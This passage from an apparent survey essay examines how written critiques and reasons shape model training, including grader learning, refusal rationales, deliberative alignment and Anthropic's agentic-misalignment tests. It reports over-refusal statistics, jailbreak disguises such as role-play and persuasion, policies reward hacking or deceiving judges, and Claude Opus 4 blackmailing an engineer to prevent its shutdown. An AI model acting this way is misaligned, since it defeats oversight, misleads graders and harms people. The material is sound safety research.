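A better control would replace each critique with irrelevant text. Kapusuzoglu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) tried this with a different method in *Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement*. Their student model reads a problem, its own answer and a teacher's critique, and learns to write the teacher's improved answer. They conclude that the gains depend on the critiques being specific and relevant, although replacing the critiques made no difference on a set of grade-school problems. Because the student only read critiques, the result is only indirect evidence about models that learn to write them.

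The critic need not be a stronger model, which is evidence against the third possibility, that the text passes on a stronger model's knowledge. In two rows of the table, Gemma 4 31B was both student and expert, and learned from its own critiques of its attempts. Training on critique and correction together raised its success rate by 4.3 points in customer service and 7.9 in the shop, and the critique alone beat the correction alone by about two and a half points. A second round of self-critique added about a point in the shop, but the customer-service score fell back to 65.4%, roughly where it had started.

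But Gemma had the privileged task information when it criticised itself. When Zeng and colleagues withheld that information from the expert reviewing the three smaller models' customer-service attempts, success after training fell by 7.5 points on average, about half of the gain from training. The weakest model lost 12.4 points and Nemotron lost 2.6. This experiment used critiques and corrections together, and an expert without the reference solution may also flag the wrong steps, so worse explanations don't account for all of the loss. Still, a good part of the benefit came from facts about the task that the student didn't have.

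Expert knowledge alone was also not enough to improve the smaller models in the shop. When they imitated the expert's own attempts, their success rates fell to between 15% and 19%, below where they had started. They kept searching until they ran out of turns, apparently because they had learned how the expert explores but not when it stops. In customer service, imitation worked about as well as critiques overall, with better results for two models and worse results for the third.

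In a further test, the expert replaced every flagged action as the models shopped. The untrained models needed between 4.8 and 6.0 replacements per purchase and the critique-trained ones between 2.7 and 3.7, so the trained models had evidently learned to avoid the errors that the expert flags. Yet with the expert's help they bought the right item only 68% to 75% of the time, compared with 80% or 81% for the untrained models. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the errors the expert misses had become more damaging. The failure isn't general, since in customer service the trained models did better than the untrained ones with the expert's help too. But the shopping results look like what one would expect if the critiques had removed a list of faults without making the models better shoppers in other respects.

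The gains survived further training in the one case the researchers tried. They trained Nemotron on customer service with 300 steps of GRPO from three starting points: the untrained model, the model trained on critiques, and the model trained to imitate the expert. The run from the critique-trained model finished about 5 points ahead of the other two on tasks outside the training data. The run from the imitation-trained model earned more reward on the training tasks than the run from the untrained model, but did no better on new tasks.

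### When writing critiques makes a model worse

The idea of training on critiques predates the work on agents. In *Critique Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Yue and Chen (2025) trained models to criticise flawed answers to mathematics and science questions and found that this worked better than training them to imitate correct answers. On most tests, a Qwen mathematics model trained on 50,000 critiques matched or beat a version trained on more than two million examples. They also report that the method is robust to the choice of critic.

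Later comparisons are less favourable. Kapusuzoglu and colleagues applied critique fine-tuning to Llama-3.1-8B, with a 70-billion-parameter Llama as the critic. The average on five sets of mathematics problems rose only from 41.3% to 41.5%, while imitating the same teacher's answers raised it to 43.7%. Critique fine-tuning with critiques from GPT-4o reached 43.5%, so the critic seems to matter. The researchers' own method, which puts the critique in the input, gained 5.4 points more than critique fine-tuning with the same teacher. Critique fine-tuning also lowered accuracy on IFEval, a test of following instructions, from 76.9% to 55.6%.

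Luo and colleagues got an even worse result when they trained Qwen2.5-7B to write the brief comments that another model had made on its answers. Its average score on five mathematics tests fell from 27.0% to 9.1%.

This is probably because every training target in critique fine-tuning is a critique, so the model drifts towards writing reviews when it should be answering. Zeng and colleagues' models wrote critiques only in reply to a message asking for one, and were also trained on ordinary steps in between. Their critics also had privileged information, whereas Luo and colleagues' comments were often no more specific than "unclear and disorganized". Text that explains a fault can evidently teach more than a corrected action, depending on what the text contains and how the training separates describing a fault from doing the task.

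### Asking for an answer that would earn praise

Luo and colleagues' own method, the feedback-conditional policy, reverses the direction by training the model to write the answer that drew a given comment. Training has two stages. The first uses comments from GPT-5-nano on one correct and one incorrect answer to each problem. In the second, the model writes new answers to prompts that contain praise, and GPT-5-nano comments on them. The model then trains on each answer paired with the comment it actually received, so an answer that was meant to earn praise but drew a complaint becomes an example of what earns complaints.

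GPT-5-nano also gave each answer a score, and the researchers used these scores to train the same model with GRPO. The comparison is unusually fair because the comments and the scores both came from GPT-5-nano. The figures are average accuracy in percent.

| Training | Five mathematics tests | Three general tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0 | 38.7 |
| Imitating its own correct answers | 30.4 | 44.6 |
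| GRPO on scores | 38.4 | 43.9 |
| Imitation, then GRPO | 37.1 | 47.5 |
| Comments, first stage | 28.8 | 43.5 |
| Comments, both stages | 38.7 | 47.8 |

Training on comments did about as well as training on scores, but no better. The two methods differed more in their effect on the grader's scores. With GRPO, the scores from GPT-5-nano kept rising after accuracy had stopped improving, while the comment-trained model received lower scores at the same accuracy. Luo and colleagues take this as a sign that their method is less prone to reward hacking, which is plausible, though both runs were short.

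The wording of the comments mattered only moderately. In one comparison, the mathematics average reached 35.3% with detailed comments in the style of a professional reviewer and 32.8% with casual comments in the style of an ordinary user. Some of the casual comments were little more than rejections, such as a complaint that the answer was nonsense and no help at all. Casual comments still produced about 70% of the improvement over the untrained model that detailed comments did, so most of that improvement didn't need careful explanation.

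The model could also exploit the comments. When the praise in the prompt mentioned conciseness, the model wrote shorter answers, which drew more praise for conciseness, and the answers kept shrinking. The researchers had to remove comments about length.

This training doesn't remove bad behaviour, since the model still produces it when prompted to. With praise in the prompt, the model solved 68.5% of a set of 500 problems. With a comment calling the answer incoherent and unfocused, it solved 17.1%, far below the untrained model's 63.8%. An ordinary chat model from the same family scored between 76% and 78% whichever comment it received, so the drop isn't simply how any model would respond to such a prompt. A comment mentioning superfluous code raised the share of the trained model's answers containing code from 23% to 74%.

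The model had kept the bad behaviour, learned when to show it, and become much better at showing it on request. For mathematics this is harmless and arguably a strength, since the model can learn from its failures without repeating them when asked for good work. For conduct it would be a serious drawback. A model trained this way on the VeryEasyHack answer would learn to recommend the app whenever the prompt contained the sort of comment such answers attract, and anyone could type one in. The accuracy under praise suggests this test used the model from the first stage. The second stage uses only praise, so it might weaken the response to condemnation, but nothing in the method is designed to remove it.

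### Graders that learn from written judgements

A critique can also go to the grader, whose scores then train the policy in the usual way. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) studied this on tasks that have no answer key. Qwen3-8B wrote short stories of about 1,000 words, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for the first experiment in a proposed AI alignment project. For both tasks, a stronger Claude model stood in for the human expert. It wrote a detailed critique, deliberated about the score and then gave a score out of 100.

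Training directly on the expert's scores improved the stories by 39 points and the plans by 18, but required on the order of 100,000 expert judgements, far more than people could supply. Ye and Benton therefore built a substitute grader from the same model as the policy and measured how much of that improvement it recovered. With only the expert's instructions in its prompt, the grader recovered 8% for stories and 39% for plans before the policy began to exploit it. Adding the expert's feedback to the prompt, as worked examples or as a marking guide, recovered at most about 35% in either task.

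Fine-tuning the grader to write out the expert's full judgements worked much better. The researchers collected fresh judgements at intervals as the policy changed, and with enough judgements they recovered the entire improvement in both tasks. For stories, a twentieth of the judgements recovered about 80% of the improvement.

They then trained a story grader on the expert's scores alone, using as many judgements as the largest version trained on written judgements. The policy exploited it within 200 steps. Each update with new scores brought the grader back into line with the expert, but the policy exploited it again within 200 steps. Graders trained on written judgements could stay in use for 500 to 800 steps at a time.

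The numbers in the written judgements seem to have contributed little. In another variant, the grader wrote its own judgement with the expert's comments in its prompt, then learned to write that judgement without seeing the comments. This recovered about 80% whether or not the prompt included the expert's score. A person who can explain what is wrong with a story but doesn't know whether it deserves 62 or 68 could therefore supply useful supervision.

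Ye and Benton ran each method just once or twice and tested the score-only grader only on stories. Besides having different training data, that grader gave its score immediately, whereas the others wrote out their reasoning first. This extra computation could have made the others harder to fool.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) helps to separate these two differences. A large OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, scored answers to a wide range of requests, and smaller Qwen3 graders learned either its scores alone or both its reasoning and its scores. The two kinds of grader then agreed with the large model almost equally well on a fixed set of answers, but they differed when used to train policies. Policies soon exploited the score-only graders, while a 4-billion-parameter reasoning grader produced a policy that the large model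 rated far above the one from a 14-billion-parameter score-only grader. Graders that practised reasoning without seeing the large model's reasons didn't achieve the same results, so reasoning before scoring wasn't enough by itself. Giving the score-only graders a written marking guide didn't help either.

### Rewarding a grader for the right reasons

Both of those experiments used reasons from a model. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, used critiques written by people. They first compared graders' critiques with human ones and found flawed reasons behind 26% of the correct verdicts from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 44% of those from a grader with 7 billion parameters. Some of the flawed critiques were false, and others focused on trivial points and missed the main fault. *R-Align* (2026) reports rates as high as 62% for one 32-billion-parameter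 grader, and suggests that policies amplify the unreliable cues such a grader rewards.

Wang and colleagues gave their grader one point for a correct verdict and a bonus if its main arguments overlapped enough with those in a human critique. A wrong verdict earned nothing, however good the arguments. Human critiques are expensive, so a second model learned to predict the bonus for answers without one. A 7-billion-parameter grader trained with the bonus averaged 63.4% on seven tests of its verdicts, compared with 61.6% without it. (The paper reports the first average as 64.8%, but the seven scores it lists average 63.4%.) The effect on policies looked larger. After 100 steps of training a policy with each grader, other models preferred the answers of the policy whose grader had the bonus 52.3% of the time and those of the other policy 39.4%, with the rest tied.

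*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) also rewards graders for reasons that match human ones, and reports that the resulting policies improved by 7% in creative writing. But the bonus did less well in a later comparison, *EnGRICH*, in which Li and colleagues trained graders on 60,000 pairs of answers, a fifth of them with human critiques. Wang and colleagues' method averaged 66.3% with one base model and 67.2% with another, while plain training on verdicts averaged 65.9% and 67.4%. Policies trained on the two kinds of grader also hardly differed.

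Li and colleagues' own method, which averaged 69.2% and 70.3%, keeps more of the human critique's content. It breaks the critique into key points, marks each one as covered, missing or wrong in the grader's version, and shows the grader these marks when all its attempts at a verdict have failed. A policy trained on this grader rose from 84.8% to 87.1% on IFEval, while policies trained on the rival graders fell slightly. If that comparison is fair to the older method, reducing a critique to one bonus point loses much of its value for the grader.

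### How far a better number can go

The policy receives only scores in all these experiments. Reasons make those scores harder to exploit, so the policy can train for longer before its behaviour diverges from what the expert wants. The policy therefore gets some of the benefit of an explanation through the scores alone.

This shows that the training signal is robust, but not necessarily that the policy is. Ye and Benton tested their policies on new prompts of the same kind as the training prompts, with a judge that scored the same qualities. A policy could do well on this test by learning what kind of story the judge scores highly. Whether it would also behave well in a different situation depends on how it generalises from scores, which none of the experiments on graders measured.

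The robustness of the signal is also limited. Liu and colleagues found that the policies trained with reasoning graders earned their high ratings by learning to write answers that deceive judges, including the large model that had supplied the reasons and a separate judge from OpenAI. A grader that learns to reason like the large model may also learn its blind spots, in which case the large model's approval is no evidence that the policy has improved.

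## Refusal training with and without reasons

Refusals are a good test of whether reasons matter, because a trainer can vary only whether the model learns to decline a request with a stock sentence, an explanation or both. Testing the model on harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones then shows whether it learned to recognise the danger or only the words. For example, "How do I blow up a balloon?" shares almost all its words with "How do I blow up a house?"

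Experiments on refusal training with and without reasons measure behaviour, but only whether a model answers a request. None of them includes bare rejection. A stock refusal is a correction because it shows the model what to say instead, so the experiments compare corrections with and without a rationale.

### Statements and rationales

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, split refusals into a statement, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and a rationale that explains what is wrong with the request. They took 256 harmful requests and their refusals from an existing dataset, in which most refusals opened with a statement and then gave reasons. They used a large Llama model to create three sets of rewritten refusals, containing only the statement, only the rationale, or both. They then mixed each set with 1,024 ordinary instructions and answers, and fine-tuned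 four pretrained models (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B) on each mixture.

They also wrote the rationales in two ways, request-specific and generic. For a request about making counterfeit money, they began the request-specific version with a statement that counterfeiting is illegal, while in the generic version they wrote that "this kind of behavior" is illegal.

The tests used two sets of harmful requests and two sets of harmless requests that resembled them. Another language model judged the replies and applied a strict standard to the harmless requests. For example, it counted a reply as a refusal when a model asked about shooting a goal in football apologised for having no body before offering tips. The judge's decisions agreed closely with those of human graders.

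Kim and Kim summarise each model with an F1 score, which combines the share of harmless requests that the model answered (recall) with the share of its answers that went to harmless requests (precision):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

Precision was above 0.9 in all the main comparisons, so differences in F1 mostly reflect false refusals. The table below shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B, with the percentage of requests answered in the middle columns.

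| Safety answers used in training | Harmful, AdvBench | Harmful, MaliciousInstruct | Lookalikes, XSTest | Lookalikes, OKTest | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement only | 3 | 2 | 48 | 44 | 0.62 |
| Rationale only | 2 | 6 | 71 | 60 | 0.77 |
| Statement and rationale | 2 | 2 | 39 | 41 | 0.56 |
| Generic rationale only | 3 | 2 | 66 | 60 | 0.75 |
| Request-specific rationale only | 4 | 5 | 80 | 72 | 0.84 |

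The model trained on rationales alone answered many more lookalikes than the one trained on statements alone, and naming the requested action helped further. Harmful compliance hardly changed on AdvBench but rose from 2% to 6% on MaliciousInstruct. Part of that rise may come from the choice of judge, since the rationale-only Llama answered 2% of the MaliciousInstruct requests when GPT-5.1 graded the same models.

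If reasons teach a model what makes a request dangerous, adding them to a stock refusal should reduce false refusals, but the third row shows a slight increase. That increase is not consistent across models. Kim and Kim repeated the experiment on two smaller and two larger models. Across all eight models, adding a rationale after the stock refusal raised the F1 score in four and lowered it in four. The rationale alone scored higher than both alternatives in all eight.

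A likely explanation is the order of the words. A language model writes from left to right, so a model that has learned to open with "I'm sorry" has already committed to refusing before it writes the reasons. It can learn to write a good rationale without using it to decide whether to refuse. Two results fit this explanation. Moving the statement to the end of the refusal raised Llama's score from 0.56 to 0.71, and the models that Nguyen and colleagues trained to reason before deciding refused far fewer harmless requests.

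However, the generic rationales scored 0.75, well above the statements alone, even though they explain much less than the request-specific ones. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from removing the stock opening, and less from the content of the explanation.

### The effect of a fixed opening

Kim and Kim tested the opening separately by putting "Thank you for asking!" in front of every rationale. The phrase contains no refusal, yet Llama's score fell from 0.77 to 0.61, close to the 0.56 it reached with a stock refusal. The other three models also answered fewer lookalikes. Asked how to fix a crack in a pipe, the model trained with the polite opening thanked the user and recommended a plumber, while the rationale-only model explained how to use epoxy putty. The models had apparently learned to begin their replies to a certain kind of request with a fixed phrase, then continue as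 they always had after it.

Varying the refusal statement helped only partly. With 15 different wordings, Llama's score rose to 0.69. But Gemma did no better than with the fixed statement or the rationale alone, and Mistral began answering about a tenth of the harmful requests.

In another experiment, the researchers added a stock refusal to an answer only if the request contained a chosen word, such as "shoot". This affected about 51 of the 256 examples. The Llama model then answered 72% of harmless requests containing "shoot", down from 88% after training on rationales alone, while its answers to harmless requests about drugs didn't change. Compliance fell for the chosen word in all 20 pairings of word and model, but it sometimes fell for other words too. Llama answered 60% of harmless requests containing "money" after training on rationales alone, but only 42% when the refusals were attached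 to any of the other four words.

These experiments are better evidence than the paper's attribution analysis, which looked for the words in a request that most affected a model's response. The researchers blanked out one word at a time, measured how much the model's uncertainty about its first output token changed, and inspected the influential words by hand. For the rationale-only Llama model, these words were meaningful in 78 of the 79 XSTest lookalikes. With the statement included, they were meaningful in 7, merely risky-sounding in 48 and irrelevant in 24. The results on OKTest were similar.

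The contrast is striking, but uncertainty about the first token doesn't measure the same thing in both models. When a model has a stock opening for refusals, the first token largely settles whether it will refuse, so the uncertainty reflects that decision. In the other model, a first token such as "Blowing" could begin either a warning about houses or instructions for balloons, so the uncertainty is partly about phrasing.

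Length explains little of the difference between statements and rationales. When Kim and Kim cut each rationale to its first sentence, making it about as long as a stock refusal, Llama scored 0.80. Asking the trained models to think step by step when answering didn't eliminate the difference.

Reasons had a different effect on adversarial requests, which use disguises or pressure to get past a model's safety training. The researchers measured the percentage of these harmful requests that each model answered, averaged over four test sets.

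| Model | Statement only | Rationale only | Statement and rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25 | 20 | 21 |
| Mistral-7B | 27 | 15 | 16 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16 | 13 | 14 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15 | 15 | 16 |

In three of the four models, reasons improved resistance to attack even when they came after a stock refusal, although in that position they didn't help the model recognise harmless requests. The improved resistance may be because a model that has learned a rationale has more than one way to refuse when an attack disrupts the usual opening, but the experiment didn't test this.

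### Teaching the boundary with examples

A trainer can also reduce false refusals without giving reasons, by choosing better harmless examples. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, took harmful training requests and removed only the harmful part. A request about breaking into a filing cabinet and stealing documents became one about opening the cabinet legally. They then trained an uncensored Llama model on the harmful requests paired with refusals. The model refused 4% of the harmless versions before training and all of them afterwards. When they added ordinary harmless requests to the training, with four times the weight of the harmful ones, the model still refused 71% of the harmless versions.

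*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) attributes this spread to similarities in how a model processes harmful requests and harmless requests that resemble them. It also reports that false refusals appeared early in the fine-tuning of a small Qwen model.

To fix this, Xue and colleagues trained the model to answer the harmless versions. They compared 248 such examples with about 22,000 ordinary instructions.

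| Harmless data used with the refusals | Grade-school maths problems refused | Difficult lookalikes refused | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before safety training) | 0% | 17% | 86% |
| 22,000 ordinary instructions | 96% | nearly 100% | 1% |
| 248 matched examples | 1% | 59% | 8% |

The matched examples worked far better than a much larger number of unrelated ones, even though they did not explain how the two kinds of request differ. A pair of contrasting examples can evidently convey some of what a reason would. But the model still refused more than half of the difficult lookalikes, and it answered more harmful requests than the model trained with ordinary instructions did.

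Training on more refusals without contrasting examples can make a model refuse more harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. When Kim and Kim raised the number of safety examples from 256 to 1,024, the share of these requests answered by Llama fell from 46% to 25% after training on refusal statements alone, but stayed at about two thirds after training on rationales alone.

Reasoning does not always prevent false refusals either. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) compares two safety methods for reasoning models, SafeChain and R2D. SafeChain produced few false refusals but gave limited protection against harmful requests, while R2D reliably refused harmful requests but also refused many harmless ones. In *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (2026), a method that teaches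 models to assess harm as part of their reasoning also produced false refusals, until the researchers increased the training set from 500 to 3,000 examples. They attribute the improvement to the wider range of harmful and harmless requests in the larger set. Even when a rationale explains which requests to refuse, the model still seems to need examples of both kinds.

### Unfamiliar attacks

A model that has learned why a request is harmful should recognise the same request in disguise. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge*, tested this with a method called Safety Reasoning with Guidelines. They first trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 harmful requests paired with direct refusals and on 30,000 helpful answers. The model refused nearly all plainly worded harmful requests but often complied when the request came inside a role-play,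 in code, in a different tense or with a persuasive justification.

The researchers then tested whether the model lacked the knowledge to handle these attacks or just failed to use it. They drew many answers to each attack and counted the attack as successful only if every answer was unsafe. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded against the model trained on refusals and against one trained on reasoning.

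| Disguise | Refusals, one answer | Refusals, best of 64 | Reasoning, one answer | Reasoning, best of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Role-play | 45.5 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Code | 58.0 | 16.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Change of tense | 50.0 | 20.0 | 17.0 | 0 |
| Persuasion | 92.0 | 32.0 | 44.0 | 4.0 |

Wang and colleagues conclude from the fall in the "best of 64" column that the refusal-trained model already had enough knowledge about safety. This is plausible but goes beyond the evidence. A model that refused at random 5% of the time would have a 96% chance of giving at least one safe answer in 64 attempts, whether or not it understood the request. Repeated sampling shows that the refusal-trained model could produce safe answers, but not that it could tell when to give them.

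Training on more refusals did not reliably make the model more resistant to attacks. When the small dataset was replaced with the large one, the success rate rose from 31.5% to 45.5% for role-play attacks and from 84% to 92% for persuasion, though attacks that changed the tense of a request succeeded less often. A 70-billion-parameter model trained on the same refusals complied with almost 95% of the encoded requests, presumably in part because it was better at decoding them.

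The researchers explain the failure with an informal bound from the theory of domain adaptation, which concerns models that face data unlike their training data:

$$\epsilon_{\text{test}} \leq \epsilon_{\text{train}} + d(p_{\text{train}}, p_{\text{test}}) + \lambda.$$

The model's error on new attacks is at most the sum of its error on training requests, the distance $d$ between its representations of the two kinds of request, and a term $\lambda$ that training can't remove. Refusal training made the error on training requests small. But in a two-dimensional plot of the model's internal states, disguised harmful requests lay among the helpful ones, far from the plain harmful requests the model had learned to refuse. After training on reasoning, most of them lay closer to the plain harmful requests.

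To produce the reasoning, Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4o each harmful request with written instructions to work in steps, reflect on its progress, score the safety of its reasoning and consider the score in its answer. They kept the responses that followed the instructions and ended in refusal, then removed the instructions from the prompt and trained the model to produce both the reasoning and the refusal.

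Reasoning alone didn't account for the result. In a smaller experiment, role-play attacks succeeded 31.5% of the time against a model trained on refusals and 30.0% against one trained only to reason in steps. Adding reflection and a safety score lowered the success rate to 11.0%, and requiring the model to base its answer on the score lowered it to 4.5%. In one example without that requirement, the model described its planned reply as harmful, gave it a safety score of zero and then wrote it anyway. The final version had learned to act on a low score by explicitly deciding to refuse.

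The reasoning model was also able to apply new guidance given in the prompt. An automated attack that repeatedly rewrites a request succeeded 68% of the time against the 8B reasoning model and 96% of the time against the refusal-trained one. When the researchers added a guideline about fictional roles to the prompt, the rate fell to 14% for the reasoning model and did not change for the refusal-trained model. This is some evidence of a more general ability, since the guideline wasn't in the training data.

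Wang and colleagues measured helpfulness with coding, mathematics and tool use. None of these tests would reveal false refusals, so some of the added resistance to attacks could have come from a general tendency to refuse. Training on reasons was also less effective against the hardest attacks than two existing methods that train the model's internal representations directly, without written reasons. Persuasion succeeded 26% of the time against a Llama chat model trained on reasoning, compared with 4% and 2% for those methods.

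### Deliberative alignment

Teaching models to reason about safety rules became prominent in December 2024 with OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment*, by Melody Guan and colleagues. Earlier methods, including Constitutional AI, had used written rules to produce or judge training examples without showing the model the rules, so it had to infer the standard from many labelled cases. OpenAI wanted to teach the model the text of the rules directly.

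The procedure began with a reasoning model trained to be helpful, without any safety data. OpenAI put the relevant safety policy in the model's prompt, collected its reasoning and answers, and filtered them with a grader that could see the policy. It then deleted the policy from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on the examples that passed the filter. Because the reasoning cited the policy, the model learned both the rules and how to apply them. A final stage of reinforcement learning used scores from the same grader. The method is close to the self-distillation described earlier, except that the prompt contains a general rule instead of feedback on a particular answer.

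OpenAI reported that its o1 model resisted attacks better and refused fewer harmless requests than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. In one example, a user encoded a request for help hiding payments from the police. The model decoded it, recalled the policy on wrongdoing and refused. The comparison can't isolate the effect of the rules because o1 was a different kind of model from the others, one that reasoned before it answered. Researchers have since used deliberative alignment as a baseline in experiments on how agents behave.

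Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, ran a closer comparison on two 8-billion-parameter models, a Llama chat model and a reasoning model called Deepthought. They used the same 500 harmful requests and changed only the answers. One version of each model learned a single stock refusal, another learned to reason from detailed rules, and another from a short principle and some example cases. The table gives the percentage of successful attacks for two methods, one that repeatedly rewrites a request and one that uses misleading persuasion.

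| Training | Llama, rewriting | Llama, persuasion | Deepthought, rewriting | Deepthought, persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.4 | 19.4 | 84.0 | 48.7 |
| Stock refusal | 37.1 | 9.0 | 51.4 | 6.1 |
| Reasoning from rules | 38.0 | 15.0 | 79.9 | 39.7 |
| Reasoning from cases | 30.5 | 12.2 | 78.6 | 31.1 |

This is the best evidence against the view that reasons make refusals more robust. The stock refusal beat reasoning from rules in every column and reasoning from cases in three of the four. But it also made both models much less helpful on XSTest's harmless requests. A model trained 500 times on the same sentence may resist attacks because it refuses almost anything that looks suspicious. In an extreme case from *ThinkSafe* (2026), a very small Qwen model trained on direct refusals declined 83.6% of harmless XSTest prompts.

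Jin and colleagues' results differ from those of Wang and colleagues, whose refusal-trained models failed against the same two kinds of attack most of the time. Wang and colleagues started from pretrained models and included 30,000 helpful answers in the training data, which would have discouraged indiscriminate refusal. Jin and colleagues used only harmful requests to fine-tune models that could already hold a conversation.

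The kind of reason also mattered. Example cases led to fewer successful attacks than detailed rules in all four columns, and to more helpful answers. In a separate test without training, putting the full rules in the prompt made every model less helpful. Jin and colleagues suggest that long rules encourage a model to match words against a list, so that it treats a question about how to "eliminate" jobs at a company as a threat. A model that uses a written reason as a list of forbidden terms can therefore develop the same superficial habit as one trained on stock refusals.

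It also matters which model writes the reasoning. Pathmanathan and Huang trained student models on safety reasoning written by several teacher models. Larger teachers didn't reliably produce safer students, but weaker teachers did more damage to the students' general ability. A 14-billion-parameter student that learned from a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher lost about half of its performance on mathematics and general knowledge.

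### Safe completions

All of these methods train the model to either answer or refuse. OpenAI moved away from this approach in August 2025. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) point out that requests for the same information can sound innocent or malicious depending on their wording. OpenAI's o3 model gave full technical details when asked a neutral question about igniting fireworks, but refused when the wording was slightly more suspicious.

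Their alternative judges the answer instead of the user's apparent intent. During fine-tuning, the model learns to choose between a full answer, a limited answer that leaves out dangerous detail, and a refusal with a brief rationale and a suggestion of something safer. In reinforcement learning, one grader scores the answer's helpfulness $h$ and another its safety $s$, both from 0 to 1, and the reward is

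$$r = h \times s.$$

Suppose a full answer to a dangerous question scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, a curt refusal scores 0.1 and 1, and an explained refusal scores 0.5 and 1. The rewards are then 0, 0.1 and 0.5. The earlier training rewarded correct refusals, whereas this reward encourages the model to explain the refusal and offer an alternative. The helpfulness grader explicitly gives credit for well-reasoned refusals.

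OpenAI tested the method by comparing two versions of a model similar to its o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. Reviewers compared the answers to 2,000 real user requests related to illegal behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's policies. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained model's 30% of the time, with the rest tied. The share of answers with the lowest safety rating was a third lower for the safe-completion model.

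In a larger, automatically graded test, the safe-completion model was safer on requests with unclear intent and about as safe overall on malicious ones, though slightly less safe on those about illegal activity. Its unsafe answers tended to be less harmful. Its helpfulness on malicious requests rose by more than a point on a four-point scale. On that scale, a plain refusal scores 1, safety advice 2 and a useful alternative 3, so a model trained to add advice and alternatives would score higher even if its understanding of the danger hadn't changed.

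The comparison between the two versions is a well-controlled test of the whole method, but it doesn't isolate the effect of reasons. Safe-completion training builds on deliberative alignment, in which models already reason about written policies. It changes the goal from refusing correctly to being as helpful as safety allows, adds limited answers as an option, and rewards explanations in refusals. Any of these changes could have produced the improvement. Models may also have difficulty giving limited answers outside OpenAI's tests. *DUAL-Bench* (2025), which tests models on requests that combine text and images, found that the GPT-5 family gave safe completions only 7.9% of the time on average, the highest rate of any family it tested.

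To measure what the reasons contribute, OpenAI would need to train another version with the same reward for safe alternatives but no credit for explaining why the model declined. If that version handled unclear requests equally well, the gain would more likely have come from the change of goal than from the reasons.

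## Anthropic's experiments on teaching Claude reasons for its conduct

Refusal tests measure whether a model will help someone do harm. A model working as an agent, with access to email and other software, can also do harm that nobody requested. In 2025, Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* described simulations in which models from several developers did this, for example by blackmailing an engineer to prevent a shutdown. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in up to 96% of runs.

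In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried several ways of training Claude out of this behaviour and checked how far each carried over to other situations. They compared training examples containing more ethical reasoning with examples containing less, but didn't train any version of the model on rejection without explanation.

In one version of the blackmail test, Claude has access to a company's email and a goal of serving American interests. It learns from the emails that an employee called Kyle is about to wipe it, and that Kyle is having an affair. In a typical failure, the model described blackmail as "an ethical gray area" and decided to threaten him anyway. Two other tests give the model a chance to sabotage research or to frame someone for a crime. Researchers call these scenarios honeypots because each contains a planted temptation. Kutasov and colleagues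 also used an automated audit that looks for a much wider range of misconduct.

Anthropic experimented mainly on Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. It had pretrained both models before publishing the blackmail scenario, so the scenario could not have been in their pretraining data.

The researchers believe the misconduct came from a gap in Claude's safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of chat without tools. When a situation was unfamiliar, the model apparently treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and acted as an AI in fiction might. In one experiment that supports this explanation, Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the scenario gave the AI a random name than when it called the AI Claude, though the rate was high in both cases.

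### Declining with more and less ethical reasoning

Kutasov and colleagues first tried training Claude on situations like the tests. They had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios with the same structure as the honeypots, sampled the model's own responses, and kept about 10,000 in which it refused to misbehave. This training lowered Sonnet 4's average rate of misconduct across the three tests only from 22% to 15%. Choosing responses with Anthropic's preference grader worked even less well. The researchers suspect that the grader, like Claude at the time, was bad at judging how to behave in these situations.

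They then added instructions to the prompt while the model wrote its responses. The most effective instructions were to think carefully about the role of AI agents, to oppose deception, and to object openly to unjust rules while leaving the final decision to humans. The researchers again discarded any response in which the model misbehaved. They deleted the instructions from the prompts before training, as OpenAI had done with its policies in deliberative alignment. The model discussed its values more often in the resulting responses, and training on them worked much better.

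| Training data for Sonnet 4 | Approximate size in tokens | Misconduct on the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Near-test scenarios, misdeed declined | 30 million | 15% |
| Near-test scenarios, more ethical reasoning | 29 million | 3% |
| Near-test scenarios, more ethical reasoning, larger set | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |

The researchers got similar results when they repeated some of the comparisons with exactly 8,000 transcripts in each set, so the number of examples doesn't explain the difference between 15% and 3%. But the plain examples also included some reasons. In one published example, a model that assesses ship repairs refuses to sabotage a rival system because that would "compromise my integrity". In the corresponding example written with the instructions, a model lists its ethical obligations, calls its performance measure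 unfair, and plans to record the problem openly and raise it through proper channels. The better training set contained more reasoning, but it also showed the model doing something more constructive than refusing.

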